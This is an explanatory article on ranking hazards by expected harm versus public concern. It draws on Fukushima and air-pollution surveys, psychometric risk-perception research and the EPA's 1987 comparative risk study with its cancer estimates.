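# Ranking technology hazards by expected harm rather than public concern

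## Hazards, expected harm and public concern

Risk ranking orders hazards by the harm they are likely to do, so that people with limited money, staff or attention can start with the worst. Environment agencies have done it since the 1980s, health researchers do it on a global scale, and AI researchers have recently taken it up. Their rankings often differ from how the public would rank the same hazards by concern.

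Radiation from Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors suffered severe core damage after the tsunami of March 2011, is a hazard that many people fear more than its known harm warrants. In a national web survey of March 2025, 38.3% of respondents thought it likely (33.0%) or very likely (5.3%) that the radiation would harm the health of later generations in the affected area, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *放射線健康影響のリスク認知に係るWEBアンケート調査結果*. Yet ten years after the accident, the UN's scientific committee on radiation knew of no ill health among residents that could be attributed directly to radiation, and had seen no credible evidence of extra birth defects, stillbirths or low birth weights (UN Information Service, 2021). The committee expects any future effects to be too small to discern, though not necessarily zero. The ministry's *Health Effects of Radiation*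 goes further and states that children born after the accident will not be affected, but the ministry is not neutral, since it runs a campaign to lower the public's estimate of the risk. Fukushima's own residents seem less worried than the national respondents. The share of residents expecting such effects had fallen to about 20% by fiscal 2023, according to the ministry's *放射線による健康影響等に関する統一的な基礎資料* (2026).

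Air pollution is the opposite case. It contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023, by the estimate of the Health Effects Institute (2025), a research organisation that tracks air quality and health. Among risk factors for early death the Health Effects Institute places it second, behind high blood pressure. But 47% of the world's adults say they are not worried that the air they breathe could seriously harm them, while 77% do worry about traffic accidents. Those answers come from the World Risk Poll, a survey behind Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026). The poll drew on more than 143,000 interviews in 140 countries, according to Khaleej Times' *Despite UAE's high temperatures, residents among least worried about extreme heat* (2026). (The Japanese survey was about likelihood and the poll about worry, so nobody should set the 38% against the 47%.)

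### The terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it harms anyone. Risk also includes the chance that the harm occurs. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrated the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. More safeguards reduce the risk, but never to zero.

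Specialists do not agree on what "risk" means. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) calls a single agreed set of definitions unrealistic and lists seven acceptable ones for risk alone. Expected harm, the quantity used for ranking, is narrower. It is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm, for a stated population and period.

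Smoke from cooking fires illustrates the other terms. Almost 2.6 billion people, about a third of the world, live with pollution from solid fuels burned at home for cooking. The burning fuel is the hazard. The *pressure* is the route by which an activity acts on people, ecosystems or systems, here the release of fine particles into a room. *Unfinished Business* (1987), a study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, calls this a "stress agent". *Exposure* is how much, how often and how widely the pressure reaches what it can harm. Here it covers the concentration of particles in the room, the hours people spend there and the 2.6 billion people exposed. The *effect* is the result in the body, such as heart or lung disease. The *endpoint* is the kind of harm the analyst chooses to count. One effect can have several endpoints. For example, for the chronic diseases that air pollution causes,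 the Health Effects Institute gives both 6.8 million deaths in 2023 and 161 million lost years of healthy life.

*Public concern* is how worried people say they are about a hazard, or how risky they rate it. The answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. When interviewers name traffic accidents, 77% of people say they worry about them. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that when interviewers ask people to name the greatest risk to their daily safety in their own words, only 14% say road accidents, although this is still the most common specific answer, and 15% cannot name any risk.

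In Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, corrupt government officials ranked first, AI harming the political process third, and AI hurting the economy seventh. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), David Brancaccio treated the list as a kind of triage that shows people who want to improve the world where to begin. Deciding where to begin also requires estimates of how probable each event is and how much damage it would do, which a ranking of fears doesn't contain.

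Asking people what harm they have suffered does not give an estimate of expected harm either. In the World Risk Poll, 12% of adults reported serious harm from the air in the past two years, but polluted air often damages health over a much longer period. The poll also cannot include people who have died, so its count of workers harmed on the job leaves out the roughly 3 million work-related deaths that the International Labour Organization estimates occur each year.

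### From probability to expected harm

Written out, expected harm is

$$E[H] = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $h_i$ is the harm if it happens. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-100 chance this year of an accident that injures 500 people and a 1-in-10 chance of one that injures 20. The expected harm is 5 + 2 = 7 injuries a year. The idea is old: *Definitions and Terminology* traces it to a paper that Abraham De Moivre wrote for the Royal Society in 1711.

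Nobody can usually look up $p_i$ and $h_i$ directly, so analysts break them into steps. Aven and colleagues give a chain of three terms: the probability that the hazard occurs, times the probability that it then reaches the thing at risk, times the expected damage if it does. Ranking methods tend to need one more split:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = F \times N \times q \times s$$

Here $F$ is how many times a year the pressure occurs, $N$ is how many people it reaches each time, $q$ is the probability that a person it reaches suffers the effect, and $s$ is how bad the effect is, in units of the endpoint. If the endpoint is deaths and the effect is death, $s$ is 1. For an ecosystem, $N$ might be hectares of wetland. Separating the factors is useful because different people know different ones. An engineer may have good records of leaks but not know how the leaking substance affects the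 lungs. An error in any factor changes the result in proportion, so a leak rate ten times too high gives an estimated death toll ten times too high.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong expected harm. Suppose there are ten chemical releases. Nine are small, each reaching 100 people and injuring 1% of them. The tenth reaches 10,000 people and injures 10%. The true average is about 101 injuries per release. But the average number of people reached is 1,090 and the average of the ten injury rates is 1.9%, and multiplying those gives about 21. This is nearly five times too low because the release that reaches the most people also injures the largest share of them. The formula is a sum because harm needs to be calculated separately for small and large releases, then added together.

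Kaplan and Garrick disliked reducing risk to an expected value, because a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths then has the same value as one certain death, though the two risks clearly differ. They preferred to keep the full list of scenarios, each with its probability $p_i$ and consequence $x_i$, and to plot the chance of harm at or above each level. Aven and colleagues are a little more lenient, accepting that expected values can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". Ranking requires putting hazards in order, so people who make rankings generally accept the loss of information, which is greatest for hazards whose harm comes mostly from rare disasters.

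The sum also leaves out any outcome that is not on the list. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category for everything the analyst has not thought of, and estimating its probability partly from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This replaces a vague worry with a number that people can dispute, though the estimate may still be poor.

### Two invented hazards

A hypothetical town of 100,000 people has a chemical warehouse and many old gas heaters. On average, a toxic cloud escapes from the warehouse once every 200 years, reaches 2,000 people downwind and kills 2% of them. The heaters leak fumes into homes 2,000 times a year. Each leak reaches 2.5 people on average, and 0.1% of the people exposed die. In a survey, 70% of residents say they worry about the warehouse and 15% about the heaters.

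| | Warehouse | Heaters |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure occurs, times a year ($F$) | 0.005 | 2,000 |
| People reached each time ($N$) | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Chance of death for each person reached ($q$) | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.2 | 5 |
| Residents who worry | 70% | 15% |

By expected deaths the heaters are 25 times worse. By concern the warehouse comes first, and comfortably.

### What to fix before ranking

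Heaters rank first in the table, which ranks hazards by deaths across the whole town in one year with present safety equipment. Changing the measure of harm, the area, the period or the safety equipment can change the order.

The ranking of hazards can depend on which population is considered. The 2,000 people downwind of the warehouse face a yearly risk of death from it of 10 in 100,000. Their risk from heaters is 5 in 100,000, if their heaters are typical of the town's. These residents are right to put the warehouse first, but a town-wide ranking would not show this.

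The period matters when rates change. If the council replaces every faulty heater within a year, the heaters account for 5 deaths in total, and the warehouse reaches the same total after 25 years. The *Risk Lexicon* from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards includes a period in its definition of the probability of harm by tying that probability to the expected duration of the hazard. The unit of exposure can matter as much. Aven and colleagues mention both deaths per year and deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. In a year, a trade with 10 deaths in a billion working hours has more deaths than a trade with one death in a million hours, but its rate per 100 million hours is a hundred times lower.

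The ranking also depends on the endpoint, meaning the type of harm counted. If the town counts dead fish in the river, the heaters' expected harm drops to zero. An endpoint can also leave out harm caused by public concern itself. Japan's environment ministry notes that worry about hereditary radiation effects leads to discrimination and to doubts about marrying or having children, and a count of radiation injuries includes none of this.

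Existing controls are easy to forget when ranking hazards. Suppose chemicals leak inside the warehouse once in five years, and a scrubber catches 39 out of 40 leaks. Without the scrubber, the expected toll would be 8 deaths a year, more than the toll from the heaters. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) explains that the agency's 1987 study compared only the risk that remained after the controls then required by law. A hazard may rank low in such a comparison because its controls work, so a low rank would be a poor reason to remove them.

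The analyst also has to decide what counts as part of a hazard. In *The false promise of nuclear power*, a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, Landrigan and Lundberg (2026) objected to an article that had judged nuclear power by its reactors alone. They wanted to count harm from the whole fuel cycle, including lung cancer among uranium miners. They oppose nuclear power, but their point is fair as long as it applies to every hazard on the list, so that coal's total also includes harm to coal miners.

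### Estimated risk and perceived risk

Nobody can observe expected harm, so the "actual" risk that people often contrast with perceived risk is an estimate. Even the figure of 7.9 million deaths from polluted air is inferred, because researchers cannot identify the people whom cleaner air would have saved.

Kaplan and Garrick argued that risk depends on what the observer knows. In their example, somebody had put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. The man would have said there was no risk in reaching in, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said there was plenty. They argued that "absolute risk" therefore always turns out to be "somebody else's perceived risk".

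Official estimates of harm can change substantially, as they did after the Fukushima accident. The UN committee published radiation doses for the public in its 2013 report. Later evidence indicated that some were too high, especially those from food and drink, and the committee revised them using better monitoring data and better information about what people had eaten. The committee also examined a large rise in thyroid cancers detected among exposed children. It judged, on the balance of evidence, that the rise was due to ultrasensitive screening, which finds abnormalities that would otherwise go unnoticed. A raw count of cases would have suggested that radiation was the cause.

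An estimate of expected harm and a statement of public concern are both opinions in a sense, but the estimate is easier to correct. It is calculated from parts, such as a dose, a number of people and a rate of illness, so someone with better data can replace one part and recalculate. An answer of "very worried" can't be corrected this way, but it may still reflect knowledge that the analyst lacks, such as a local resident's knowledge of a nearby hazard.

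### Who makes the rankings

The EPA's 1987 study was an early attempt by an environment agency to rank hazards by risk. About 75 senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems on four kinds of risk: cancer, other illness, ecological damage and damage to welfare. They found that federal effort followed public opinion more closely than their own risk estimates. Hazardous waste sites, which they rated relatively low, got far more attention and money than indoor air pollution, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In 1990 the agency's outside science advisers recommended that it focus its efforts where it could reduce risk most. States and cities ran their own versions of the study. Richard Minard, who directed Vermont's, wrote in Resources in 1996 that officials hoped for better management decisions and the political momentum to change priorities.

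Health researchers rank risk factors to show which cause the most death and illness in a population. Governments keep registers of national risks for emergency planning. Engineers and mining companies also rank hazards, often with tables that combine rough grades of likelihood and consequence. NASA adopted this practice from the US military in the late 1960s and 1970s. In *Risk ranking*, Burgman (2005) warns that such grades are especially vulnerable to quirks of perception and inconsistent expert judgement.

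An expert's answer can therefore be a perception as well. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on what the Forum calls a perception survey, which asked academics, business leaders, officials and others about 33 global risks. AI researchers also have to ask specialists, because many of the failures they want to rank have never happened, so there is no record from which to take $F$ or $q$. To rank these failures by expected harm, they need the specialists to estimate the probability and severity of each one, not only say how much it worries them.

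## What drives public concern about hazards

When people rate how risky a hazard is, they consider more than the number of deaths it causes. In the 1970s, psychologists began to study what else matters, using the psychometric method. They ask people to rate a long list of hazards for overall risk, then to rate the same hazards on qualities such as how new each one is or how much control people have over it. They then look for the qualities that correlate with high risk ratings.

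### Dread and unfamiliarity

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the founding study in 1978. They gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and the members' husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies that included nuclear power, vaccinations and skiing. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, describe the task closely because they later repeated it. Participants who judged risk considered the chance of dying, put the 30 items in order, gave the least risky a 10 and rated the others against it, so that an item twice as risky got a 20. Everyone also rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

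- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people singly or in large numbers
- whether people feel dread at a gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) compared League members with students, Active Club members and experts in risk assessment. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. The experts were more worried than lay people about X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power. For the 25 items with technical estimates of annual deaths, the experts' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those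 estimates, compared with 0.62 for League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for students. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths.

Many of the nine qualities overlap. People usually think, for example, that the risks they take voluntarily are also well known and controllable. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores that can approximately reproduce all the ratings. With two factors,

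$$z_{hj} \approx a_{j1} f_{h1} + a_{j2} f_{h2}$$

where $z_{hj}$ is the average rating of hazard $h$ on quality $j$, rescaled so that every quality has the same mean and spread. The hazard's scores on the two factors are $f_{h1}$ and $f_{h2}$, and the $a$ terms, or loadings, give the weight of each factor in that quality. The calculation produces numbers without names. Researchers name a factor by looking at which qualities load heavily on it. Fischhoff and colleagues called one factor dread risk, because it combined mass deaths, near-certain fatality and gut-level dread. They called the other unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, and it combined newness, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor knowledge. The grouping is not completely fixed, since lack of control has joined the dread factor in later studies.

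In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) review a 1985 analysis in which the two factors accounted for 77–84% of the variation in ratings of the nine qualities. Hazards' scores on the factors accounted for roughly 50–61% of the variation in lay ratings of overall risk, but only about 4% of the variation in the experts' ratings.

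Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, yet people see them very differently. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013, nuclear power scored 5.28 out of 7 for dread and 5.97 for killing many people at once, against 2.49 and 2.01 for X-rays. In the 1979 study, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly. It put the odds against such an accident at about 2 million to 1 in a year with 100 reactors running, which works out to less than 0.002 expected prompt deaths a year. The official figure excludes later deaths, so it isn't quite comparable with the respondents' estimates. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein thought that fear of disaster explained much or all of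 the gap for nuclear power, but only a little of it for most of the other items.

People ranked hazards by risk in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber collected risk ratings online from 33 US adults who had passed attention checks, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the one from 1978. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were at the top. In 1978, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted it made safer, but by 2013 that relationship was weak and statistically insignificant. Handguns had the highest risk rating, but on average participants wanted them hardly any safer. The average may hide a split, because participants could also answer that a higher risk would be acceptable. Even so, a high risk rating should not be read as a request for government action.

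### Concern about the environment

*Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk* (McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic, 1995) covers perceived danger to nature, whereas the studies above asked about danger to people. In it, 68 students at the University of British Columbia rated 65 items for general risk to natural environments and on 30 other scales. Nuclear war came first, followed by loss of animal species and ozone depletion, with climate change 12th. Outdoor recreation came last, just below scuba diving.

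The researchers built their scales from focus groups, where people talked about sadness, anger and disgust, some of them close to tears, but nobody mentioned personal dread. Factor analysis gave five factors: impact on species, benefits to humans, impact on humans, avoidability, and knowledge of the impacts. Impact on species had the strongest correlation with overall risk (0.58). Avoidability had none, though control matters a lot in studies of health risks. According to Willis and colleagues, items whose impacts seemed better known also got higher risk ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity raised concern. The sample was small and young, and the list counted some problems twice by including both a cause, such as emissions of ozone-depleting gases, and its consequence. But the results are a good reason not to assume that dread and unfamiliarity explain concern about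 every kind of harm.

A larger survey put the same environmental questions to the public and to experts. Its results appear in Project Learning Tree's *Perceived Risk for 24 Activities*, a handout for students, which credits Michael Slimak's 2003 doctoral dissertation at George Mason University. Slimak and Dietz (2006), in *Personal Values, Beliefs, and Ecological Risk Perception*, published the study in a journal. In the summer of 2002 they had mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of the public and to selected risk professionals at the EPA. The handout gives scores out of 5 from 291 lay people and 148 experts. These are nine of the 24 items:

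| | Public rank | Expert rank | Public score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | 1 | 19 | 4.32 | 3.35 |
| Sewage | 3 | 20 | 4.05 | 3.33 |
| Radiation | 4 | 21 | 4.00 | 2.79 |
| Population growth | 6 | 1 | 3.90 | 4.61 |
| Wildlife habitat loss | 7 | 2 | 3.90 | 4.37 |
| Global warming | 10 | 3 | 3.78 | 4.36 |
| Pesticides | 11 | 11 | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| Wetland loss | 13 | 4 | 3.68 | 4.23 |
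| Invasive species | 19 | 9 | 3.29 | 3.86 |

The ranks make the disagreement between the public and experts look wider than it is. The public's scores for its 5th- and 14th-ranked items are only a quarter of a point apart, so a small change in scores could move global warming several places. The disagreement is also concentrated in a few items. The correlation between public and expert ranks is 0.37 across all 24 items, but rises to 0.76 when hazardous waste, sewage and radiation are excluded.

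Slimak and Dietz conclude that the public worries more about unlikely events with severe consequences, while professionals worry more about long-term damage to whole ecosystems. That conclusion fits radiation better than sewage, which isn't an unlikely event. Perhaps lay respondents were thinking partly of their own health, since waste, sewage and radiation can all harm people directly. The professionals, who all work for one agency, used the same five-point scale as the public, so their ranks aren't estimates of expected harm either.

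### The EPA's ranks against the polls

The EPA had noticed a similar disagreement in 1987, when the task force behind that year's risk study compared its ranks with Roper Organization opinion polls from 1984–86. Frederick Allen, a task force member, described the comparison in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) and called it rough. Of the 15 problems in the polls, chemical waste disposal worried the public most, followed by water pollution, chemical plant accidents and outdoor air pollution. Indoor air pollution was 10th and the greenhouse effect last. The task force was also worried about outdoor air, but it rated hazardous waste sites medium to low, indoor air pollution high for health risk, and global warming high for ecological and welfare risk.

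The agency's actual priorities followed public opinion more closely than the task force's ranks, and the reason is not obvious. *Science, Values, & Risk* attributes the agency's heavy spending on hazardous waste to the public's belief that waste sites are the country's most serious environmental threat. GAO also points to about a dozen environmental statutes, each with its own standards, which left the agency little freedom to move effort towards the largest risks. In *Comparative Risk*, David Clarke reports that 70% of the agency's $6 billion budget for 1990 went to two programmes, one for building sewage treatment plants and one for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Congress writes such laws partly in response to voters, so it is hard to separate the effect of public opinion from that of the statutes.

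Allen suggested that experts think about society as a whole while the public thinks about personal risk. The polls on toxic waste don't support this well. While 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, only 36% knew of toxic waste problems in their own community, and 16% thought any waste was close enough to threaten their health. Most people who worried about waste were apparently worried for other people or for the country.

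Allen's account of global warming is more convincing. The worst effects of warming were far in the future, it had many causes and no obvious culprit, and few people in the mid-1980s had heard much about it. Allen expected concern to rise as people learned more.

### Why public concern differs from estimated harm

The simplest explanation for the public's errors is lack of information, which must be part of the answer because even the task force had to work hard to assemble its estimates. Psychologists have tried to explain why people err in particular directions.

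One proposal is that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports studies in which students and League of Women Voters members estimated how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. People usually knew which causes were the most and least common. But they judged accidents to be as deadly as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many people, and homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. They also overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism.

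People generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. This pattern alone is weak evidence about memory, since cautious guesses near the middle would also produce it. The errors about homicide and stroke are better evidence because they concern specific causes of death, one dramatic and the other not. The absolute numbers are not very reliable, because estimates changed by as much as a factor of five depending on whether researchers first told people the death toll from car accidents or the much smaller one from electrocution. When Fischhoff and MacGregor asked how deadly influenza is in two equivalent ways, the answers were 393 and 6 deaths per 100,000 cases.

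News coverage could supply the memorable examples. Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, but accidents were the subject of more than three times as many articles. The number of deaths reported correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates of the number of deaths. Holding the true death rates constant raised the correlation to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other, so people were not simply tracking the real figures. This is strong evidence that coverage and belief are correlated, but it does not show which causes which. Slovic and colleagues note that editors may also print what readers already care about.

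People may also neglect probability and respond to whether a disaster could happen at all. An engineer who lists the many improbable ways buried nuclear waste might escape can leave an audience more worried, because nobody had realised that so much could go wrong. The evidence Slovic and colleagues give for this is mostly anecdotal and includes complaints from supporters of nuclear power. Small probabilities can also make people too relaxed. A driver has about a 1-in-3.5-million chance of a fatal accident on one trip, which hardly seems to justify wearing a seat belt, but over a lifetime of 40,000 trips the chance is about 1%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts, but the researchers did not know whether they would wear them.

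Distrust of government may also contribute to public concern. In EPA Journal, Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation argued that 25 years of hearing that government was part of the problem had left Americans alienated from it, and that this "poisons communication" about risk. That may well be true, but Davies gives no measurements. Concern could also cause distrust, since Slovic and colleagues expect people who see a risk as large to distrust experts who dismiss it. Trust has the least direct evidence of the explanations discussed here.

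Peter Sandman, a professor of environmental journalism, combined several of these ideas into a formula in the same issue of the journal. He called the death rate "hazard" and everything else that upsets people "outrage", and defined risk as the sum of the two. Outrage is higher when a risk is involuntary, unfair, unfamiliar, memorable or morally offensive, when people cannot control it, and when officials seem arrogant or dishonest. Sandman imagined one hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country, and another with a 1-in-10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year. He thought people would probably accept the first and certainly reject the second.

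Sandman's sum of hazard and outrage can't be used to measure risk, because deaths and outrage have no common unit and he offered no way to weigh them. It has better support as a list of things that affect concern. Psychometric studies measured several of the same qualities and found that dread and fatality in particular go with high risk ratings. But the same people rated both the qualities and the risk, so someone who already thought nuclear power was dangerous may have called it dreadful for that reason.

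A 1988 experiment by Kraus and Slovic partly avoids this problem. They told participants which technology a set of hazards belonged to, such as railways or pesticides, but described the individual hazards only by seven qualities, without names, so participants could not rely on an opinion about a familiar hazard. The seven qualities explained 92–96% of the variation in the average participant's risk ratings. This shows that people can use such qualities to judge risk, but they may not use them to the same extent in ordinary life, when they also have names, news and memories to go on.

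Sandman thought outrage was part of what risk means, not a mistake. His view is an argument for taking public concern into account as an expression of legitimate values.

### The dispute over averages

Critics of the psychometric method have long objected that it averages people's answers before analysing them. When Slovic's group reanalysed its data by comparing individuals, the correlation between dread and rated risk fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.19. Sjöberg found that nine psychometric scales explained, on average, 22% of the variation between people in their ratings of a given hazard, and concluded that the method's apparent success came mostly from averaging.

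Willis and colleagues think that the critics changed both the question and the calculation. The original studies compared hazards, while most of the critics compared people. Suppose Ann gives nuclear power 6 for dread and 40 for risk, and X-rays 2 for dread and 10 for risk. Ben gives nuclear power 5 and 80, and X-rays 1 and 20. Both rate the hazard they dread more as riskier, so dread can explain why nuclear power ranks above X-rays. It cannot explain why Ben rates nuclear power as riskier than Ann does, since he dreads it less.

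A fair test compares hazards separately for each person, which Kraus and Slovic's data allow. The share of variation that the qualities explained fell from a median of 94% for averaged ratings to 69% for individuals, with a range of 27–98%. Even the 69% arises partly by chance, because seven qualities unrelated to risk would still explain about 23% of the variation among 32 hazards. Marris and colleagues found a larger drop, with the typical correlation between a quality and rated risk falling from 0.53 to 0.28. Willis and colleagues, who studied 30 lay people and 34 environmental hazards, found a much smaller drop than critics usually report. Averaging therefore exaggerates how well the qualities explain concern, though Sjöberg overstated the problem. The averages remain useful for predicting which hazards will worry a population, but they are a poor guide to what will worry a particular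 person.

### Experts' own biases

Experts' ratings in the 1979 study had no relationship with any of the nine qualities, but their judgement can still depend on what information they are shown. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that would not start. Some people saw the full diagram, and others saw one missing half the main branches (ignition faults and two others). Both versions had a category for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures in that category. Those who saw the shortened one should have put 46.8% there, but their figure was only about double the first group's. Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

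Experts can also be badly overconfident. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges did. If their errors were independent and their confidence justified, that would happen about once in 128 attempts. The official reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study were "certain" that the study's error bands were too narrow, so its figure for the worst nuclear accident is also less certain than it appears.

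There is less evidence here about experts' values. Willis and DeKay (2007) surveyed 56 people from government, industry, environmental groups and the general public, and found that people's group predicted their environmental beliefs and sense of obligation. Specialists from different organisations may therefore bring different values to a ranking, though this does not show that their ranks would differ. *Reconciling scientists' beliefs about radiation risks and social norms* (2007) predicts that scientists on opposite sides of a polarised debate will favour systematically different assumptions for setting safety standards.

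The experience of the EPA's task force is a more practical reason to be wary of expert impressions. According to Allen in EPA Journal, at least some of the results surprised every member after they reviewed the evidence.

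## Ranking hazards from measured exposure

The EPA's 1987 task force split into four groups, one for each kind of risk. The cancer group had the easiest harm to count, because analysts treat all cases of cancer as equivalent and can add them together, but it still could not rank the 31 problems by arithmetic alone. Its members did no new research. They collected estimates that the agency had already made for particular regulations, summarised them on data sheets, compared them, and changed the order where they thought the numbers were misleading.

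### From potency to yearly cases

The calculation begins with a substance's potency, the extra risk of cancer from one unit of exposure over a lifetime. For formaldehyde in air, the EPA used a potency of 0.000013 for each microgram per cubic metre. Someone who breathed one microgram per cubic metre for 70 years would have about a 13-in-a-million chance of getting cancer from it.

Good data from people existed for only a few substances, so most potency estimates came from experiments on animals. Researchers give the animals large doses to make any effect visible, while people are usually exposed to much smaller ones. To estimate the risk to people from the animal results, EPA scientists adjusted for body size and assumed that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive species tested, unless they had evidence to the contrary. They also used a model in which the risk at low doses rises in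 proportion to the dose.

Exposure depends on the concentration of a pollutant that people encounter and the number of people who encounter it. For a few air pollutants, the analysts had measurements from monitors. For most, they estimated how much each source released, modelled how it would spread through the air, and combined the result with census data. They assumed that everyone stayed at home for 70 years, that the ground was flat, and that indoor air was the same as outdoor air.

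For air pollutants the formula was

$$I = \frac{U \sum_i C_i P_i}{70}$$

where $I$ is the number of cancer cases a year, $U$ is the potency, $C_i$ is the concentration at place $i$ and $P_i$ is the number of people there. Dividing by 70 turns cases per lifetime into cases per year.

Suppose that a million people breathe air with 10 micrograms of formaldehyde per cubic metre, and another 200,000, who live near factories, breathe air with 50. Multiplying each concentration by the number of people exposed to it and adding the results gives 20 million. Multiplying that total by the potency gives 260 cases over a lifetime, or about 3.7 a year. Half of these cases are among the people who live near factories, who make up a sixth of the population.

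The group's estimate for town landfills is a real example. Analysts modelled how chemicals would leak from landfills into wells over 300 years, and found an average lifetime cancer risk of 8 in a million. About 600 people lived within a mile of a typical landfill, and the country had 39,100 landfills, counting closed ones. So the yearly total was

$$\frac{0.000008 \times 600 \times 39{,}100}{70} \approx 2.7$$

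which the EPA rounded to three. More than three quarters of those landfills had closed, and the analysts were especially unsure what was leaking from them. Multiplying averages also assumes that the leakiest landfills have neither more nor fewer neighbours than the rest.

The estimate for pesticide residues on food needed more guesswork. Analysts studied seven chemicals and assumed that food carried the maximum residue the law allowed, which gave an average of 100,000 cancer cases per lifetime for each chemical. More detailed work on some pesticides had found that people's actual exposure was about 50 times lower than this method implied, so the analysts divided by 50. Dividing by a 70-year lifetime then gave roughly 30 cases a year per chemical. They multiplied this by 200, their estimate of the number of farm pesticides that might cause cancer. They had extrapolated that number from animal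 tests. About 200 of the 600 pesticides in use had been adequately tested, about 60 of those looked like possible carcinogens, and the analysts assumed that as many as a third of all 600 would too.

The result was 6,000 cases a year. Without the division by 50, it would have been nearly 290,000. The total is too high if the seven chemicals were more potent or more widely eaten than the other 193.

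### The 1987 cancer ranking

The group sorted the problems into five categories by size of risk, then put them in order within each category. These are 12 of them, with the EPA's estimates:

| Rank | Problem | Estimated cancers a year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Indoor radon | 5,000–20,000 | Radon and its decay products |
| 1= | Workers' exposure to chemicals | About 250 | 4 of more than 20,000 substances |
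| 3 | Pesticide residues on food | About 6,000 | 7 chemicals, scaled up to 200 |
| 4= | Other indoor air pollution | 3,500–6,500 | Mostly tobacco smoke |
| 4= | Consumer products | 100–135 | 4 of about 10,000 chemicals |
| 6 | Toxic outdoor air pollutants | About 2,000 | 20 substances or groups of substances |
| 7 | Ozone depletion | 10,000 extra by 2100 | Skin cancer |
| 8 | Inactive hazardous waste sites | Just over 1,000 | 6 chemicals, scaled up from 35 sites |
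| 9 | Drinking water | 400–1,000 | 23 substances |
| 10 | Applying pesticides | About 100 | Scaled up to 200 chemicals |
| 15 | New chemicals | No estimate | Nothing |
| 22 | Common outdoor pollutants, such as lead and ozone | No estimate | Nothing |

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of soil and rock and collects in houses. The estimate of its harm had the best evidence, because researchers had followed miners who breathed known amounts and counted their lung cancers. The agency adjusted the miners' risk for the slower breathing of ordinary people and applied it to measurements from homes across the country. The estimate was still uncertain by a factor of four and was rising as more householders tested their air.

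Workers' exposure to chemicals tied with radon for first place, though its estimate of 250 cancer cases a year was perhaps 20 to 80 times smaller. Seven other problems had higher estimates. But the 250 cases came from only four chemicals, formaldehyde, methylene chloride, tetrachloroethylene and asbestos, which the group had picked because it had data on both their potency and workers' exposure to them. Workers were exposed to thousands of others, often at high concentrations and indoors. Published estimates of the share of all cancer deaths due to work ranged from a few per cent to 20%. That is several thousand to 20,000 of every 100,000 cancer deaths in the country, so a yearly total far above 250 was plausible. The group was right not to take 250 as the answer, but it had no calculation showing that workers' exposure should tie with radon rather than rank, say, fourth. Scaling up from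 the four chemicals would not have helped, because if the others were as harmful on average, the total would be about 1.3 million cases a year, which is hard to believe.

For ozone depletion, by contrast, the group used its judgement to rank the problem lower than its figures indicated, because the estimate of harm depended heavily on future emissions of ozone-depleting gases. Damage to the ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light through, which causes skin cancer. The EPA's main table projects 10,000 more deaths a year by 2100, though an appendix gives the same number as cases. For melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, projected extra deaths among people then alive or born in the next 88 years ranged from 12,100 with low emissions to 502,800 with high emissions.

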